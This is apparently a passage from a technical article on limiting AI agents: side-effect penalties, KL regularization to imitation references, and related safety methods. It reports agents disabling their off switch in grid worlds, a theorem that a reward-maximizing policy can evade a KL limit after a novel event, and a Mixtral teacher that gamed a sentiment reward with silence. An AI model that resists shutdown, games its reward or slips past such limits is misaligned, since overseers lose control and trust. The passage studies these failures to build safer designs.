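- *What would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.* This avoids both problems, provided that the penalty also looks ahead to delayed effects. But if the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing always means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car costs nothing extra.

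Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline for the driver, but note that such baselines are hard to define for general tasks. Where a trusted reference policy exists, it is an obvious candidate for the baseline.

In their three small grid worlds, an agent using relative reachability with the third baseline avoided all the bad behavior, but they chose each penalty weight using a hidden score of what the designer really wanted. The exact method also compares all pairs of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a grid world.

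### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They choose a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the highest expected discounted reward that the agent could still earn under reward i after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

the sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|.

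The agent's reward is then its ordinary reward minus this sum multiplied by λ and divided by a scaling factor. The sum is also a distance in an embedding, but each coordinate is how well the agent could do at some goal, so two states are close if the agent could do about equally well at each goal from either state.

Surprisingly, random auxiliary rewards were enough in a test where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner. Turner and colleagues used five reward functions, each assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1. They conclude that preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals often preserves the ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody knows what that is.

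Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds. The full version avoided pushing the crate into the corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt and blocking a pallet. It also completed its task in every world except the one with the off switch, where it could reach the goal only by disabling the switch. An ordinary reinforcement learner failed the first three tests. Relative reachability, with the second baseline above, failed the tests with the off switch and the vase. But Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five with their baseline and a penalty on gains as well as losses, so the experiment doesn't show that attainable utility is the better measure.

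A penalty on gains can discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that prevents its own shutdown can pursue more goals than it could after being shut down, so a penalty on losses alone gives it no reason to leave the switch working. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalizing gains also discourages improvements that people want.

Delayed effects caused another failure. In one example, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps. If it disables the switch on the first step, comparing that action with a single step of doing nothing gives a penalty of only 1, because the agent could still disable the switch on the second step. Comparing it with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.996. The version without a model of the environment failed this test. The full version looked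 nine steps ahead using a perfect model, which a designer won't have outside a simulator.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a test suite for side effects based on Conway's Game of Life, and was cautious about whether either method would work in large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks. With a single random auxiliary reward, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many but not all of the side effects.

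### Does a good ground cost need human values?

These results suggest that reversibility and scale cover much of what a distance measure needs to capture. Flooding a site, breaking equipment and disabling an off switch all remove options, and a designer can detect this loss without knowing what people want.

But reversibility and scale depend on how the designer describes the world. Suppose the state records whether a worker is alive and whether a crate has a permanent ink mark, and neither affects anything else in the model. Under the simple version of relative reachability, killing the worker and marking the crate each receive a penalty of 0.5, because each puts half the states out of reach. Random auxiliary rewards don't distinguish the two on average either. Swapping the labels "dead" and "marked" would leave the penalties unchanged, and ratio-based measures have the same limitation.

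A richer description helps. Suppose it also includes ten machines that only the worker can switch on and off. Killing the worker then makes nearly all of the 4,096 states unreachable, so the penalty is almost 1, while the penalty for marking the crate is still 0.5. Attainable utility separates the two much better. For a patient agent with random rewards, the best available state drops in value by about 0.33 on average if the worker dies and by about 0.0002 if the crate is marked. But both measures then register the death because only the worker could operate the machines, which is a poor stand-in for why the death matters.

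Some tasks require irreversible effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Under their penalty, the agent would break the eggs only if the reward for the omelette outweighed the penalty. Cutting a hospital's power for an hour, by contrast, is harmful but reversible, and the simple version of their penalty would be zero once the power could be restored. They propose learning from human feedback how much each state matters, and Turner and colleagues suggest using auxiliary rewards related to the task, such as rewards for handling vases or cleaning. Both proposals bring in human values, although in a much cruder form than a complete reward function.

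A crude ground cost may be enough because the Wasserstein guarantee needs only an upper bound on harm. Setting the cost between two states too high wastes some of the agent's budget on a harmless difference, but setting it too low breaks the guarantee. A cautious designer can therefore start with all different states equally far apart, which amounts to total variation, and reduce the cost only for differences that people have judged harmless, such as a lamp left on or "shut" for "closed". This requires many small judgments, and a single wrong one, such as putting the test database close to the live one, could let the agent cause a disaster while its measured distance from the reference behavior stays small.

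## When the reference is a learned imitation of trusted behavior

The guarantees so far assume that the designer can measure distance from the behavior they trust. Usually they can't, because the trusted behavior is a person's, and nobody knows how likely that person is to take each possible action. Designers therefore train a model to imitate people and measure distance from the imitation. A common example is a language model trained only to predict human text.

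Training the imitation makes KL(trusted || imitation) small, and the penalty keeps KL(learned || imitation) small. But safety depends on KL(learned || trusted), which can be infinite even when both are small, as Cohen and colleagues show with an example that has only two outcomes. Suppose a human operator never opens the valve, and the reference is an imitation of that operator that opens it with probability 0.0001 at each step. KL(trusted || imitation) is then only 0.0001 nats per step. If the learned policy opens the valve with probability 0.01, KL(learned || imitation) is 0.036 nats, but KL(learned || trusted) is infinite because the operator never opens the valve.

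This can happen because KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Training also uses the direction of KL that hardly penalizes added behavior, so the imitation can easily include actions the person would never take.

More data helps in familiar situations, but slowly. Suppose that in the data, the operator waits n times in the same situation and never opens the valve. A reasonable imitation would open it with probability about 1/n, so an agent that always opens it is about log n nats away. That is 13.8 nats for a million examples, and ten times as many examples add only 2.3 nats. In a new situation, more data may not help at all.

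### What an imitator can't rule out

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns new situations. It assumes an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which uses every computer program that could predict the next action. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so shorter programs start with more weight. After each action, the imitator multiplies every program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that action. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

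Take an event that has never happened before. The argument then has five steps.

1. Start with any program that predicts the person's actions, and add an instruction to switch to nearly reward-maximizing actions once the event happens.
2. Suppose the addition takes b bits, which have to describe the event, the reward function, a target for the reward and a search procedure. The modified program then starts with at least 2^−b times the weight of the original.
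3. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio between their weights.
4. This holds for every program, so when the event happens, the modified programs together have at least 2^−b of the total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−b times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it. An agent that switches to this policy has a KL of at most b × log 2, or about 0.69b nats.

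(The published theorem divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies by it, which gives a looser bound that is also true.)

This limit covers the rest of the agent's lifetime, however long it keeps maximizing reward. The agent can also copy the imitator until the event happens, saving its whole KL budget for afterward. The theorem holds even if the people in the training data would never act this way.

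More data increases the divergence caused by the switch only by using up simple events that have never happened, and there are always more of them. For example, the step count reaching its next power of ten is always a new event, and describing it takes little more than the exponent. Going from a million steps to a trillion doubles the exponent, which adds about one bit, or 0.7 nats, to the description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

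The theorem is weaker evidence about real systems. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, although Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that neural networks generalize well because they also favor short programs. The bound may be large. If the added instruction took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, far above a tight budget for one episode, though a limit of 0.01 nats per token would allow that much over 69,300 tokens. The theorem also shows only that a nearly reward-maximizing policy exists within the budget. Training may not find that policy, and it is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward signal.

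### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model that had been trained only to predict text. In a written conversation, the agent played a teacher and Mixtral played a student. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the reference for the teacher's text. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

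They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a policy network that takes a KL budget for the whole episode as an input. For each token, the network sets how much of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixes the agent's preferred probabilities with Mixtral's to match that amount.

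With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many fit into an episode, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Most of the KL came from the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of it to make silence more likely, but was silent only some of the time.

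GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the agent with the larger budget. The original model counts as an agent with a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against original model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against original model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

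Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average budget per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and rose with the 20-nat budget. A designer who looked only at the per-token average would have expected behavior closer to the original model's.

The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The researchers discarded one of the four because that agent earned much less reward. The margins of error for the comparisons are at most about 5 percentage points, which matches what 300 independent judgments would give, so they probably don't account for differences between runs.

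It is also unclear how much of the failure came from imitation. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does in only one of 22,000 episodes, even if the reference is a perfect imitation. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but was more than 10 nats from the human behavior behind the training text. This is plausible, but nobody counted such conversations. The experiment also didn't test whether reward-maximizing behavior is usually simple, since silence would be simple whatever the reward.

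In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader compared the result to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier. The reader suggested also checking whether a summary of the text looks normal. A transcript of mutual silence would probably fail this check, but the reader presented this as an idea to test.

### Do other distances handle a flawed reference better?

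Total variation does obey the triangle inequality:

TV(learned, trusted) ≤ TV(learned, imitation) + TV(imitation, trusted).

By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL(trusted || imitation) also makes the last term small, so the designer can limit the agent's distance from the person. But this limit does little to stop reward hacking. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the optimal policy raises an action's probability above the reference's only if that action maximizes expected reward. This holds even when the reference is the trusted policy itself. Moving a given amount of probability adds the same total variation whichever action receives it, so the optimizer moves it to the highest-scoring action, even if that action is a hack the reference never takes.

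To compare the measures, suppose the human operator never floods the site but the imitation floods it in 1 percent of episodes. The KL divergence between them, in the direction that training minimizes, can be as low as 0.01 nats over a whole episode. The table applies the earlier caps to whole episodes.

| Limit on distance from the reference | Highest flood risk if the reference is the operator | Highest flood risk if the reference is the imitation |
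|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.01 | 1% | 2% |
| Forward KL of 1 nat | 63% | 65% |
| Reverse KL of 1 nat | 0% | 36% |
| Chi-squared of 1 | 0% | 11% |
| Maximum ratio of e ≈ 2.72 | 0% | 2.7% |

The measures that gave complete protection when the reference was the real operator no longer do so when it is the imitation. The maximum ratio protects best of these three because it lets the agent multiply the imitation's mistake by at most 2.72. A stricter measure therefore still helps, but no measure applied to the imitation can show whether the imitation's 1 percent came from the operator or from a training error.

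### References that are too confident

An imitation can also be overconfident in new situations. Robot controllers often use a Gaussian reference, where a neural network predicts the average action and the variance around it. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, the study of unstable training described earlier, attributes the shrinking variance to training the network to fit the demonstrations as closely as possible, which does nothing to keep the variance high elsewhere. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the predicted variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them.

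For a Gaussian reference with standard deviation σ, the KL includes the term

(difference between the average actions)² / (2σ²).

If the averages differ by 1, this term is 50 nats when σ = 0.1 and 5,000 nats when σ = 0.01. The penalty is therefore strongest where the reference has no data, and it pulls the agent toward an average action that may be a bad guess. Setting a minimum variance keeps the penalty from becoming arbitrarily large, but it still pulls the agent toward that guess.

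The study's remedy was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the data. Agents with this reference learned much better on walking and hand-manipulation tasks. But greater variance weakens the penalty in unfamiliar states. This helps an agent learn when the reward is right, but it can also let the agent exploit a flawed reward in a new situation. The reference doesn't show what the person would have done in those states, whether its variance there is low or high.

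### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes an imitator that keeps a weighted list of models of the demonstrator and asks the demonstrator when it is unsure.

1. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
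2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. Use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose three models remain, and they assign probabilities of 0, 0.0001 and 0.3 to opening the valve. The imitator never opens the valve on its own. It waits with probability 0.7 and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.3, and the answers gradually show which models are wrong.

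Cohen and colleagues propose using this pessimistic imitator as the reference. If the true model of the demonstrator is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The ratio learned/imitator is then at least as large as learned/trusted for every action, so

KL(learned || trusted) ≤ KL(learned || pessimistic imitator).

Any policy within the KL budget relative to the imitator is therefore also within that budget relative to the person, and a policy with a finite KL cannot take an action that the person would never take. The probability that the true model is never discarded is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight.

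The agent also has to be allowed to ask for help, because the imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and sometimes no policy is close to it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks less and less often. The expected sum of the cubed asking probabilities over all time is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³.

This is finite but can be huge. With two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.005, it is 960 million, so the theorem alone would allow the imitator to ask at every step for that many steps.

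The toy example went much better. An imitator chose restaurant preferences for three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. It started with a list of about half a million possible models of the human agent. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, and a client needed a recommendation in about 12,300 of them. Across 20 runs, the imitator asked the human an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. But the list included the true model, as the theory assumes. A real person's behavior won't exactly match any model on a list, and the designer has to choose α without knowing w.

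The bigger obstacle is computation, because nobody knows how to approximate this imitator well for something like a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a step toward it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Like any strict limit, the pessimistic imitator also blocks good results reached by unusual means. A LessWrong reader pointed out that people can recognize a cure for malaria as good even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it.

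### Methods that designers can run

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* uses a similar idea with ordinary models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, draw an output from one of k models at random and accept it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the method rejects R outputs in a row, it gives no answer. Suppose two models each produce a given harmful output with probability 0.000001 and a third produces it with probability 0.5. With s = 2, the method accepts that output with probability about 0.000006 each time it is sampled. In general, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and the method doesn't require knowing which models those are.

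This protects well against one bad model but less well against a mistake that all the models share. Imitations trained on similar text could all give too much probability to the same simple behavior in a new situation. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the method often gives no answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) builds on the method by identifying and excluding models that are unsafe for a particular task.

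Designers can also make the reward pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic, the policy did better without the penalty. This approach avoids the flaws of an imitation, but the reward model has to give low scores to everything it might be overrating, including behavior unlike anything in its training data.

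A different approach is to measure how safe the reference is in practice. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a reference whose risk is acceptable and record how often it violates a safety rule. They then estimate the new policy's risk from the same records:

risk under learned = average over the reference's behavior of (learned/reference) × violation,

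where a violation counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Starting from the reference, they raise the maximum allowed ratio only while the estimate, with a margin for error, stays within the designer's tolerance. The reference can be an imitation, and it doesn't have to be close to any particular person, because the calibration uses its actual violations. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate risk limit sometimes even improved the results, because the method wasted fewer tests on designs that couldn't work.

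The guarantee covers average risk in an environment that stays the same, so it suits violations common enough to observe. It has the same problem as the quantilizer guarantee with one-in-a-million disasters, because a few thousand recorded runs provide almost no information about them.
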